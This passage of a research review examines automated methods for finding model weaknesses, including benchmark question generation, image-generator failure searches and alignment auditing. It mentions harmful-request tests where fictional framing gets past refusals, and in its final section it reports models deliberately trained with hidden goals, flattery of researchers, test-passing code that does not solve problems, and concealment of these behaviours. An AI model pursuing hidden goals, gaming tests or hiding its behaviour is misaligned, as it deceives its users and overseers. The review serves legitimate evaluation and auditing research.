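SEA's descriptions are much less convincing than its questions. Song and colleagues plotted the source errors, picked out two overlapping groups by eye and had a language model summarize them. The resulting descriptions, such as "Issues in Pattern Recognition" and "Over-reliance on Assumptions and Generalizations", would fit almost any list of wrong answers, and difficulty with chronology appears in both groups. The list of failed paragraphs would be more useful to a developer than these descriptions.

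### Task elicitation

Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, aim for more descriptions. They run the tested model on an existing benchmark and give another model, the profiler, some of its right and wrong answers along with its written reasoning. The profiler proposes a possible weakness and writes a question to exploit it. A language model checks each question, and the method keeps those that the tested model fails and that differ enough from earlier ones. The method then summarizes these questions into short descriptions, which Brown and colleagues call tasks.

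They applied the method to six areas, with different definitions of failure. In law, truthfulness and judging politeness, a model fails when its answer differs from the profiler's. In the tests of harmful requests and cyberbullying, it fails when a judge decides that it complied.

The forecasting test is the most original, because it needs no reference answer. It asks a model for the probability a of one event, the probability b of a second event if the first happens, and the probability c of both. The laws of probability require that a × b = c. Brown and colleagues measure how far the model is from this by

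inconsistency = |ab − c| ÷ √(ab(a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)) + c(1 − c))

leaving aside a small constant under the root. Suppose a model answers 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. The third answer should have been 0.3, and the inconsistency is 0.2 ÷ √0.40, or 0.32. This counts as a failure, since the threshold is 0.30. One such finding was that Claude 3.5 Sonnet linked progress in quantum computing too closely with progress towards general AI.

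Even this test depends on well-written questions. In one example that Brown and colleagues give the profiler, the second question asks about medals at the 2028 Olympics, but the small print of the third refers to the 2028 World Championships. A model that noticed the difference could correctly give probabilities that the test would count as inconsistent. The choice of model to write the questions also affects the score, as it did in ProbeLLM. GPT-4o's inconsistency was 0.62 on questions written by DeepSeek-R1 and 0.33 on those written by Llama 3.1 70B.

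Brown and colleagues report hundreds of tasks on which models fail systematically, compared with eight from an earlier system, but many of the tasks overlap. For example, seven of the top ten for harmful requests amount to presenting the request as fiction or a creative exercise. Each run yields only about 50 successful questions, so many task descriptions must rest on very few questions.

Some of the legal tasks may not be weaknesses. The top ones include "references specific sections" and "uses passive voice for neutrality", which describe most contracts. The summarizing step makes this likely because it picks the descriptions that best help a small language model predict the text of the failed questions, without checking whether they also fit questions the tested model got right. ProbeLLM's near misses would probably have ruled out such descriptions, since the model must also have solved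 questions in the passive voice.

Brown and colleagues had people check the 300 invented victims for the cyberbullying test, but they report no human check of the generated questions. They acknowledge that their data are noisier than a standard benchmark.

### One model in several roles

In all four systems, a language model does work that a benchmark's authors would normally do or at least review.

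| System | Writes the questions | Source of the reference answer | Decides what is a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| ProbeLLM | Mainly GPT-5.2 | The writer, with web search and Python | GPT-5.2 |
| SEA | GPT-4o | A Wikipedia paragraph, read by GPT-4o | Comparison with the reference |
| Task elicitation | Often GPT-4o | The writer, or probability theory for forecasts | Comparison with the reference, a judge or a formula |

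A model that checks reference answers catches fewer mistakes if it has the same misconceptions as the writer. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong, a checker with different knowledge might catch eight of them, while one that shares most of the writer's mistakes might catch only two. In one of the checks that Brown and colleagues describe, the profiler rates its own questions for correctness.

One of their published examples, a question about a merger agreement, has a reference answer that contradicts the agreement. The agreement requires a company's statements to be true at closing, except for inaccuracies that would not seriously harm the company. The question asks how accurate the statements must be, and the reference answer is "Accurate in all respects, without regard to any exceptions". A model that included the exception in its answer would be marked wrong, and a summarizer might then report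 that the model struggles with exceptions in contracts.

Adaptive search can multiply such mistakes. If the writer misunderstands a rule of contract law, correct answers are recorded as failures, and the selection score for that branch goes up. ProbeLLM then writes more questions based on the same misunderstanding and collects more false failures. These form a tight cluster with a clear description, so an annotator looking for the odd one out would find the group coherent. Wrong reference answers in a fixed benchmark do not lead to more questions with the same error.

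Shared errors also hide real weaknesses. If the writer and the tested model make the same factual error, the judge marks the wrong answer as correct and the search moves elsewhere. Checking the recorded failures would not reveal the weakness, because the wrong answer was recorded as a success.

Using different models for different roles helps if their mistakes differ. Brown and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V3 as the judge for politeness because Claude 3.5 Sonnet often misjudged remarks in Chinese. Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM with three writer models and report how many patterns each one found, but not whether the models found the same ones. A pattern that all three find is more likely to be real than one that only a single model finds, which may be that model's mistake.

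Evidence from outside the models is better still. Running a program shows its correct output even if the question's writer predicted it wrongly, and a Wikipedia paragraph can correct a misremembered fact. Such evidence exists mainly for questions with a single right answer, which many requests to language models, such as drafting a letter or giving advice, don't have. Huang and colleagues leave these open-ended requests to future work.

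## Searching for failures in image generators and vision-language models

Generated images rarely have a reference answer, because many different pictures can correctly show a red bicycle against a wall. Most studies therefore use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and writes text, to judge whether a picture matches the prompt or breaks the laws of physics.

Researchers also search for failures in vision-language models themselves, usually with other models supplying the answers to newly written questions.

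### How often vision judges are wrong

In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) tested such judges on 27 failure modes of image generators, including wrong colours and garbled text. They wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each failure mode, and people labelled the pictures that five generators produced. In their system, a language model turns a prompt such as "three dogs" into the question "How many dogs are in this image?", a vision-language model answers it, and the language model compares the answer with the prompt. The system's judgements matched the human labels 67.4% of the time on average. An earlier method, VQAScore, which estimates the probability that a picture shows what the prompt describes, matched them 57.7% of the time.

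The system did worst on surreal scenes, where it disagreed with people more than half the time. It came close to human performance on counting and long passages of text. But all five generators failed every prompt in those two categories, so a judge that always reported a failure would have agreed with people every time.

Hayes and colleagues also noticed two biases in the judges. On some failure modes, a judge that saw the original prompt was more likely to confirm that the picture matched it. Judges also often missed distorted human bodies, and sometimes explained them away as optical illusions.

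Newer judges do better, though not as well as people. In *UniGenBench++* (2025), a Gemini model's judgments differed from the human consensus on 168 of 1,200 checks (14%), compared with about 5% for individual annotators. Over half of Gemini's differences concerned how several elements combine or relate to one another, which many failure searches test.

Using several judges helps less than one might expect. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) asked people and three vision judges which of two pictures showed stronger evidence of a value. Pairs of judges agreed 74% of the time and pairs of people 54%, but the judges' majority verdict barely matched the human majority (kappa 0.15). The task is unusually subjective, but the result shows that models can agree with one another because they share a bias.

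### Combining objects and attributes

*FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) systematically searches for the simplest prompts that an image generator gets wrong. It starts with 758 objects, such as "dog" and "screwdriver", and 437 attributes, such as colours, materials, actions and kinds of weather. A language model rules out pairs that make no sense. Each object is the root of a tree, the second layer adds one attribute, and the third adds another from a different category. This gives about 7.36 million combinations.

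The generator draws 25 pictures of each combination that the search reaches. A judge, Qwen2-VL-72B, then answers multiple-choice questions about the object and each attribute. The wrong options come from the same category as the right one, so the question does not reveal what the prompt asked for. This should reduce the bias towards confirming the prompt. FailureAtlas then calculates

success rate = answers that match the prompt ÷ all answers

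and counts a combination as failing if the rate is below 80%. Because the rate averages over objects and attributes, it can hide a weak attribute. Suppose a generator asked for a wooden spoon draws a spoon in all 25 pictures but makes it wooden in only 15. It gets 40 of 50 answers right, or 80%, and passes. The rule can also produce false failures. An object that the generator draws correctly 85% of the time has about a 16% chance of falling below the threshold in 25 pictures.

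FailureAtlas saves most of its effort by pruning. If "dog" fails, it skips "jumping dog" and every other longer combination that contains "dog". This assumes that adding an attribute never makes a picture easier to generate, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge rare exceptions, such as "a red strawberry" being easier than "a strawberry". In a later check on SDXL Turbo, over 98% of the combinations that added one attribute to 1,000 failing ones also failed. A small network also learns to predict which combinations will fail so that FailureAtlas can test those first, which roughly doubles the speed of discovery.

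Even with pruning, the search on Stable Diffusion 1.5 required about 11 million pictures. The table shows how many of the tested combinations failed.

| Combination | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Object alone | 162 of 758 (21%) | 91 of 758 (12%) |
| Object and one attribute | 113,418 of 134,816 (84%) | 108,111 of 150,170 (72%) |
| Object and two attributes | 133,850 of 303,893 (44%) | 331,740 of 889,487 (37%) |
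| Total | 247,430 of 439,467 (56%) | 439,942 of 1,040,415 (42%) |

SDXL Turbo is the better generator, but its list of failures is longer because pruning stopped fewer of its searches early. Chen and colleagues rightly warn against comparing the models' failure totals.

The totals also overstate the number of separate weaknesses. A generator that cannot draw triangular things will fail on triangular leaves, cakes and cameras, and each counts as a new failure. Some individual findings are informative. SDXL Turbo drew a paper aeroplane when asked for a paper helicopter, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo often drew a red tomato when asked for a pink one. But a developer cannot read all 247,430 entries, and FailureAtlas does not summarize them as broader patterns.

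Chen and colleagues looked for a cause in the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They counted how often each object and attribute appeared in a random sample of one million training examples. The ones the generator drew badly were rarer on average. Many of the failing objects also appeared much less often than the average object, but this means little without the same figure for successful objects, because a few very common objects can raise the average above most of the others.

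Rarity does not explain every failure, since the generator failed on "badminton" and "sensor" even though both are fairly common in the training data. The comparison also does not show that rarity causes failures, because rare objects may be harder to draw. Training the generator on more pictures of some rare objects but not others would test whether rarity is a cause.

Chen and colleagues checked the judge by having people look at five pictures for each object and attribute. People agreed with the judge on 96% of objects and on either 84% or 86% of attributes (the paper gives both figures). With errors at this rate, a perfect generator would still score about 90%, the average of 96% and 84%, which is too high to count as a failure. But agreement was lowest for temperature, hardness and visual density, which are hard to see in a picture. If the judge recognized an attribute only 60% of the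 time, a perfect generator would score about 78% and appear to fail on that attribute with hundreds of objects. Checking a sample of the recorded failures would have shown how often this happened.

### Features for physically impossible pictures

A generated picture can match its prompt and still contain physical errors, such as a hand with six fingers. *How does my Model Fail?* (Tang, Sinha and Liu, 2025) presents a method called Matryoshka Transcoders for finding such errors. Two annotators labelled 3,410 generated pictures and found physical errors in 2,522 of them, or 74%. The researchers added 5,000 real photographs as examples without errors, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart.

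Photographs made up 85% of the examples without errors, so the classifier could do well just by recognizing what looks like a photograph, and it may have learned to do that instead of detecting errors. One of the published features is active on drawings and paintings. According to its description, their style makes them implausible, although a painting does not break any law of physics.

A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts one layer of a network from an earlier layer instead of reconstructing its input. Tang and colleagues train nested dictionaries of 128 to 2,048 features so that the smaller ones capture broad patterns and the larger ones add detail. Because all these features come from the classifier, they can help describe a generator's errors but cannot show what inside the generator causes them.

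Claude Sonnet 4.5 names each feature in two steps. It first writes down what the 20 pictures that most activate the feature have in common, then describes any physical error they share. One feature covers distorted bodies in tennis scenes, and another covers malformed text on posters. The prompt for the second step also includes the share of the feature's pictures that contain errors and a note that usually only shares above 95% indicate a clear pattern, so Claude's verdict is not independent evidence. Claude also grades the features, and Tang and colleagues report no human check of the descriptions.

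A feature counts as an error feature if at least 95% of the pictures on which it is active contain errors. Like the definition of a gap in Competency Gaps, this rule sets no minimum number, so a feature active on only five of the labelled pictures would qualify by chance 22% of the time (0.74⁵). To compare generators, Tang and colleagues calculate

error count = total number of active error features over all pictures ÷ number of pictures

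For example, if three pictures have 30, 40 and 44 active error features, the error count is their average, 38. The study ranks eight generators by error count, using 5,000 test pictures.

| Generator, as named in the study | Error count (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| FLUX | 38.0 |
| Kolors | 40.8 |
| Stable-Cascade | 43.1 |
| SDXL-large | 46.8 |
| SDXL-medium | 48.7 |
| DALL-E3 | 49.8 |
| SDXL-base | 53.1 |
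| SDXL-turbo | 74.2 |

FLUX's average picture activates 38 error features, but one distorted hand may activate several, so the picture may contain fewer than 38 errors. A count of 38 may not even indicate many errors. The largest dictionary allows 256 active features per picture, and 16% of all features count as error features, so 256 features active at random would include about 41 error features, more than FLUX's 38. The study reports no human labels for a sample of each generator's pictures, which would have shown whether the ranking is right.

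The error count also reduces the patterns to a single overall score. A generator that distorts hands and one that garbles text could both score 50, although they need different repairs. Reporting how often each feature was active for each generator would have preserved this difference.

The "DALL-E3" entry is misleading too. The study's reference for it is *DALL•E 3 XL LoRA v2*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The page describes a community add-on to another model, Fluently-XL-v2, so the ranking does not cover OpenAI's DALL·E 3.

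### Training an auditor to find errors

FailureAtlas follows a fixed list of objects and attributes. *Differences That Matter* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduces AuditDM, which instead trains a small model, called the auditor, to find the weaknesses of a vision-language model. Given a photograph, the auditor can write a difficult question about it, a caption from which an image generator makes a new picture, or an instruction for editing the photograph.

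The target model and a group of reference models then answer the question. The auditor earns a reward of 1 if the target's answer differs in meaning from the answer the reference models agree on, and 0 if it does not. Training compares several of the auditor's attempts:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts earn a reward, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two successful attempts get an advantage of about 1.7 and the other six get about −0.6. Training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

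Liu and colleagues tested the auditor on PaliGemma2-3B, a small Google model, using 20,000 image-question pairs from an existing dataset. The auditor wrote a new pair for each one. PaliGemma2-3B got 91.1% of the auditor's pairs wrong, compared with 21.4% of those written by an untrained version of the auditor instructed to write challenging questions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 supplied the reference answers. People rechecked only the cases where the two disagreed, so they would not have noticed if both models made the same mistake.

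In a separate check, Liu and colleagues examined by hand 1,000 new pairs on which the target and reference models disagreed, and found that only 81.3% were real failures. In 11.5% the question was ambiguous and both answers were acceptable, and in 7.2% the picture did not contain the answer. The 91.1% from the main test therefore looks too high. Even if every pair in that test had caused a disagreement, a similar share of false failures would leave only about 81% real ones. The two samples may differ, but the hand check is the better guide to how reliable AuditDM's output is.

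Gemma 3, another Google model, sorted the failures into categories. PaliGemma2-3B had trouble with world knowledge, reading clocks and comparing sizes. The 28B version did worse than the 3B version at counting and recognizing colours, and more often described things that were not in the picture. These results come from questions designed to cause errors, so they do not show that the larger model is worse at counting in general.

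The edited photographs provide more direct evidence about causes, because comparing two nearly identical pictures can show what affects an answer, as long as the editing tool has not changed anything else. Liu and colleagues found small changes to irrelevant objects that made the 28B model change its answer while the 3B model still answered correctly.

### Rewarding variety as well as errors

A system that earns rewards only for errors may keep asking the same kind of question. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, address this with a reward for variety. One model writes questions about 1,000 photographs, the target answers them, and a third model, the verifier, decides whether each question is valid and each answer correct. Only the question writer learns. Leaving out two scaling factors, its reward is

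reward = (new meaning + new opening) × valid × wrong answer − invalid

The last three terms are 1 if true and 0 if false. "New meaning" is 1 minus the question's similarity to the closest earlier question about the same photograph that the target got wrong. "New opening" is 1 ÷ (1 + the number of earlier failed questions that start with the same two words). For example, if nine earlier failed questions started with "How many", the next question that starts that way scores 0.1 for its opening. If its similarity to the closest earlier failed question is 0.7, it scores 0.3 for meaning, and the total reward is 0.4. A question with the same similarity but an unused opening would earn 1.3.

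Jain and colleagues tested what happened without these terms, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B as both writer and target.

| Reward for variety | Valid questions | Valid questions answered wrongly | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 66.7% | 108 |
| Meaning only | 87.2% | 56.5% | 118 |
| Meaning and opening | 83.4% | 47.6% | 126 |

The search that found failures most often tested the fewest skills, because the writer had learned to repeat a few question templates, such as "How many". A search's success rate at finding failures is therefore a poor measure of its quality. AuditDM's reward has no term for variety, so the failures behind its 91.1% success rate may include many versions of the same weakness.

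With the full reward, the method still produced more failures than simpler methods did. The untrained writer had a failure rate of 32.2%, and the best method without reinforcement learning reached 39.9%. The trained writers also tested 11 skills that the other methods missed, including detecting damage and working out how connectors fit together. But Jain and colleagues counted a skill only if it had more than 20 questions, so the other methods may have written up to 20 questions on a skill counted as missed.

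Some weaknesses persisted in larger target models. An 8B model still failed about half the questions on signs and logos, but it failed 12% of those on spotting fine differences, compared with 58% for the 3B model. As with ProbeLLM, the results depend on which model writes the questions. The 8B model failed 23.5% of questions about user interfaces when a 3B model wrote them and 50.0% when a 7B model did.

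Some failures may come from confusing questions. Jain and colleagues present one such question as a success. It asks for a traffic light to the left of a train and "south-west of the stop sign above it", but compass directions have no clear meaning in an ordinary photograph.

Gemini 3 Flash, which was not used in training, made the final judgments. In a check with five human annotations per item, it agreed with people on 80% of 2,000 judgments of validity and 75% of 1,200 judgments of failure. Jain and colleagues call this strong agreement, though guessing would give about 50% on the second task. If the disagreements about failure (25% of judgments) split evenly between missed and false failures, about a quarter of the recorded failures would be false (12.5 ÷ 47.6). That is a large error for a method that leads the best alternative by under eight percentage points, although Jain and colleagues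 report that their human study confirmed the gain.

Failures with physical consequences may be easier to verify. *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes* (2026) searches for weaknesses in driving and indoor robotics. It found that vision-language models often overlook major obstacles on the road and recommend actions that would cause crashes in simulation.

### Older generators and older judges

Most of these findings concern models that newer ones have overtaken. Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022 and SDXL Turbo from 2023. FLUX.1-dev, the best of the eight generators in Tang and colleagues' ranking, dates from 2024 and has a successor, FLUX.2-dev. GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2 lead *MDMR-Bench* (2026), which tests generators on combining several reference images, but none of the four searches covered them. The vision-language models that AuditDM and Jain and colleagues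 tested are small open models from 2024 and 2025, well behind the leading models of late 2026.

Running the searches again on newer generators would also require newer judges. The automatic judge in *GenEval* (2023), a widely used benchmark for image generators, originally agreed with people 83% of the time, close to the 88% agreement between people. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue that such fixed judges fail to keep up as generators improve, a problem they call benchmark drift.

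*EPIC* (2026) presents a method for making image generators follow prompts more closely. The GenEval judge marked 227 of the method's pictures as failures, but GPT-5.5 found that 190 of them (84%) met the prompt. GPT-5.5 can be wrong too, but if it is mostly right, a search for failure patterns that relied on the GenEval judge would mainly have described the judge's own mistakes.

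## Can the methods find weaknesses that are known in advance?

To measure what a method misses, researchers must know a model's weaknesses before the search starts. Some use made-up model results, some use labels that people had already attached to the questions, and some train a flaw into a model.

### Simulated results with ten planted weaknesses

Zeng and colleagues tested EvalTree, TextDiff and QualEval on the results of a model that did not exist. They wrote ten weaknesses for the MATH benchmark, such as solving probability problems with geometry, and ten for WildChat. A language model then marked the questions that needed each skill. For every question, Zeng and colleagues drew a right or wrong result at random, with

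probability of a right answer = p × dᵐ

Here m is the number of planted weaknesses that the question touches, p is 0.7, and d is 0.2, 0.4 or 0.5. If d is 0.2, the imaginary model has a 70% chance of solving a question that touches none of the weaknesses, 14% if it touches one and 2.8% if it touches two.

Each method received these results and produced a list of weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues compared it with the planted list by looking at which questions the two had in common:

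precision = share of a reported weakness's questions that touch a planted one, averaged over the reported weaknesses

recall = share of a planted weakness's questions that fit a reported one, averaged over the planted weaknesses

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

These are the values for lists of ten weaknesses on MATH, with d at 0.2.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
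| TextDiff | 0.479 | 0.945 | 0.636 |
| QualEval | 0.349 | 0.998 | 0.518 |
| EvalTree | 0.706 | 0.808 | 0.754 |

EvalTree had the lowest recall but the best F1, because its entries were much more precise. QualEval's near-perfect recall comes from entries such as "Employing logical reasoning and problem-solving strategies", which fits almost any mathematics problem. Vague descriptions like this can score well on recall alone, just as they can on coverage.

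One planted weakness involved Vieta's formulas, which link a polynomial's coefficients to the sums and products of its roots. EvalTree's list named the formulas. TextDiff reported "Handling problems involving the properties of polynomials and their roots", and QualEval's entry covered linear, polynomial and quadratic equations.

Zeng and colleagues repeated the comparison for lists of one to 20 weaknesses. At most lengths, EvalTree's F1 was higher than either of the other methods' best F1 at any length. The result also held when they measured the overlap on 7,500 other MATH questions.

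However, EvalTree's list is less varied than its precision suggests. Four of its ten entries concern prime numbers, factors or divisors, and none is mainly about counting arrangements, one of the planted weaknesses. Precision is an average over entries, so four versions of the same correct finding count as four correct findings.

The design may also favour methods that sort questions by skill. The planted weaknesses are phrases that name skills, and EvalTree groups questions by the same kind of phrase. GPT-4o mini both writes EvalTree's phrases and decides which questions involve a planted weakness. The test doesn't include any weakness that cuts across skills, a kind EvalTree would probably miss. But this bias cannot explain EvalTree's lead over QualEval, because QualEval also sorts questions by skill.

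The imaginary model is also easier to diagnose than a real one. Outside the planted weaknesses, it has the same 70% chance of answering each question correctly, whereas a real benchmark contains many questions that are hard for unrelated reasons. The planted weaknesses are also severe, since even the mildest setting halves the model's accuracy on the affected questions. Of the five weaknesses that EvalTree listed for the real Llama 3.1 8B, only one cut accuracy by more than half.

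### Real errors with labels from people

Stringham and colleagues tested real models with real errors. They used MathCAMPS, which has 4,900 problems and 49 labels for school skills, and two parts of MMLU, where the labels are subjects. They counted a labelled group of questions as a known pattern if it met their error-ratio threshold of 0.5.

They tested four methods, with GPT-4o writing the descriptions for each:

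- Direct prompting shows GPT-4o all the questions that a model failed and asks what they have in common.
- D5, Zhong and colleagues' method from 2023, compares the failed questions with the solved ones.
- IntegrAI, which Mozannar and colleagues published in 2023, looks for clusters of embeddings with many errors. A language model describes each cluster, then refines the description using similar questions from outside it.
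- Mapper graphs link overlapping clusters into a network and merge neighbours for as long as coverage × error ratio keeps rising.

OpenAI's o3-mini then rated how well the descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The table shows the average of the best ratings.

| Model and benchmark | Known patterns | Direct prompting | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
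| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MathCAMPS | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MathCAMPS | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, MathCAMPS | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU mathematics | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU health | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

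Direct prompting, the simplest method, did best overall. IntegrAI never scored above 3.25, even when Stringham and colleagues also gave it the tested model's written reasoning. Adding this reasoning raised direct prompting's scores in three of the seven cases and lowered them in the other four. In some of the cases where scores fell, the descriptions focused more on how many steps a problem takes and less on its mathematical content.

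The rating scale is lenient, so a 3 is worse than it sounds. For the pattern "abstract algebra", one of IntegrAI's descriptions earned a 3 by referring to complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning, without mentioning algebra. Stringham and colleagues consider a 4 detailed enough to teach to users and warn that a 3 can mislead. The judge's ratings of direct prompting differed from a person's by only 0.05 points on average, so the judge applies the scale much as a person would.

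The scores measure recall, so they don't directly penalize a method for reporting false patterns. This matters most on MMLU mathematics, which produced the two highest scores in the table. Every subject there counted as a failure, so a method could have done very well by listing the benchmark's topics without looking at which answers were wrong. MathCAMPS is a fairer test because most of its 49 skills were not failure patterns for any given model.

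A method can also score lower for finding a real pattern that cuts across the school skills, such as trouble with negative numbers, because the pattern matches no label well. Stringham and colleagues left out one skill with 0% accuracy to avoid skewing their analysis, so a method that found this most extreme weakness presumably earned no credit for it.

It is not entirely clear how they calculated the averages. They describe averaging over the known patterns, which would give recall. In their published example, however, the judge compares one of the method's descriptions, "requires addition of fractions", with each of Claude 3 Opus's four known patterns, and the highest of the four ratings becomes that description's score. If they averaged these scores, a method could do well by describing the same pattern four times.

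No method scored above 3.00 on GPT-4o's single pattern without the model's reasoning, or above 3.67 with it. Stringham and colleagues conclude that having fewer patterns does not make the task easier. One pattern is weak evidence for that, particularly since most of the methods received the number of patterns in advance and so had only one attempt. Each score is an average over three runs of the judge, which does not show whether a method would produce the same descriptions if run again.

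### Image classifiers with known blind spots

Counting false patterns requires a complete list of a model's weaknesses. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) obtained one by training image classifiers to tell whether artificial pictures of simple shapes contained a square. They created each blind spot by giving the wrong label to every training picture of a certain kind, such as those with both a square and a circle. The trained classifiers were right on almost none of the pictures in the blind spots and about 99% of the others, so they could have had few unplanned weaknesses.

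Each method could report up to ten groups of pictures. A group counted as correct if at least 80% of its pictures belonged to one blind spot. A blind spot counted as found if the correct groups together contained at least 80% of its pictures. The discovery rate is the share of blind spots found, and the false discovery rate is the share of reported groups that were incorrect.

Plumb and colleagues then planted blind spots in classifiers trained on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

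| Method | Discovery rate, shapes | False discovery rate, shapes | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

PlaneSpot, the researchers' own method, reduces the classifier's internal representation of each picture to two dimensions before clustering. Even PlaneSpot missed more than half of the blind spots in photographs, despite the looser thresholds. The false discovery rates make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because they leave out the classifiers for which a method found nothing and count only a method's top groups. There is no such rate for photographs, because a classifier trained on real pictures also has natural weaknesses, and a group that matches no planted blind spot may reflect one of those.

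Spotlight did better than Domino on artificial shapes but much worse on photographs. This is partly because Domino uses embeddings from CLIP, a network whose training data probably resembled the photographs more than the shapes. A ranking of methods on artificial data may therefore not hold on real data.

All four methods found a smaller share of the blind spots when a classifier had two or three instead of one, often because they merged several into one group. Earlier tests, including Domino's, planted only one blind spot per model, which probably made the methods look better than they were. A large language model surely has more than three weaknesses. Narrow blind spots in photographs, such as elephants with people, were also harder to find than broad ones, such as zebras.

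Plumb and colleagues tuned each method's settings on 20 extra classifiers with known blind spots. Someone searching a real model has no known blind spots to tune on, and the choice of settings can affect what a method finds. Two settings of Spotlight that did equally well on average differed clearly in whether they found broad or narrow blind spots. Plumb and colleagues also leave open whether blind spots made with wrong labels resemble natural ones.

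### What people conclude from a group of errors

The tests on classifiers score groups of pictures, but a developer needs a description. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues asked 15 computer science students to describe each of 12 groups of photographs. The photographs in each group contained the same type of object, such as a giraffe or broccoli, which a model had often failed to detect. Some groups came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot and some were random selections of the model's errors.

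Johnson and colleagues then collected photographs that fit each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for that type of object in general. They found enough photographs to test 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the groups | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
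| Random errors | 35% |

This model had no planted blind spots, so the study measures false descriptions, not missed weaknesses. PlaneSpot, which had found the most planted blind spots, did not do significantly better than a random selection of errors. The 35% for random errors is a warning that a person can write a correct description from unsorted mistakes about a third of the time.

The groups from Domino and PlaneSpot were more coherent than the random ones. On average, students found that about 13 of the 20 photographs matched their description, versus about nine in the random groups. But among the groups from the two methods, coherence did not predict whether the description was correct. When at least 15 photographs matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% overall.

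Plumb and colleagues describe how a coherent group of errors can mislead a reader. Suppose a classifier recognizes 90% of the zebras that stand near people. If a method gathers the other 10% into a group, the group will be coherent, and a reader will conclude that the classifier fails on zebras near people. The same could happen with text, so the coherence of ProbeLLM's groups is weak evidence that the tested model usually fails on the kinds of questions they contain.

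People also interpret the same group differently. Three students described each group. For groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, the three descriptions were equivalent only 25% of the time and all different 30% of the time. A single description from a language model does not show this disagreement.

### Language models with flaws trained into them

In more recent tests, researchers plant a flaw in a language model and ask an automated auditor to find it. The flaw is usually a behavior, such as flattering users. The auditor starts without benchmark results and has to question the model, much as ProbeLLM does, but without knowing what a failure would look like.

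Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three such auditors. One of them, the investigator, was tested on a model trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. It identified the goal in 13% of its attempts, whereas three of four human teams had succeeded when Marks and colleagues first set the challenge. The agent tended to stick to its early ideas, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The gain is modest, since just four independent attempts would include at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴).

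Another agent receives a description of a behaviour and builds a test for it. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it in 88% of runs. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying, and it brought out seven of ten planted behaviours. A person must then read the many transcripts it flags, so the agent mainly narrows the search. Anthropic also acknowledges that it used the hidden-goal challenge both to develop and to test the investigator, so the investigator's results may be unrepresentative.

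*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each have one of 14 behaviours. One version praises everything Anthropic researchers show it but responds normally to other people, while another writes code that passes the given tests without solving the problem.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In one, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the other, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents describing the model as behaving this way. Many of the models then revealed the behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models trained on documents revealed it in response to about 51% of test prompts. The researchers also trained models not to reveal the behaviour, in a weaker and a stronger form. This made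 the models harder to audit, and the stronger form lowered the 51% rate to about 2%.

The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then submits ten guesses. It succeeds if a model judge decides that any guess describes the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 runs per set. These are the results for some of the sets.

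| What the auditor could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with many prepared inputs | 58.0% |
| User sampling with many prepared inputs | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with many prepared inputs | 51.6% |
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Any one of these three techniques without prepared inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering in a chat. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply. None of these techniques helped when the auditor had to think up the inputs itself, but they worked well when a second model wrote a varied set of inputs, ran them all and gave the auditor the results.

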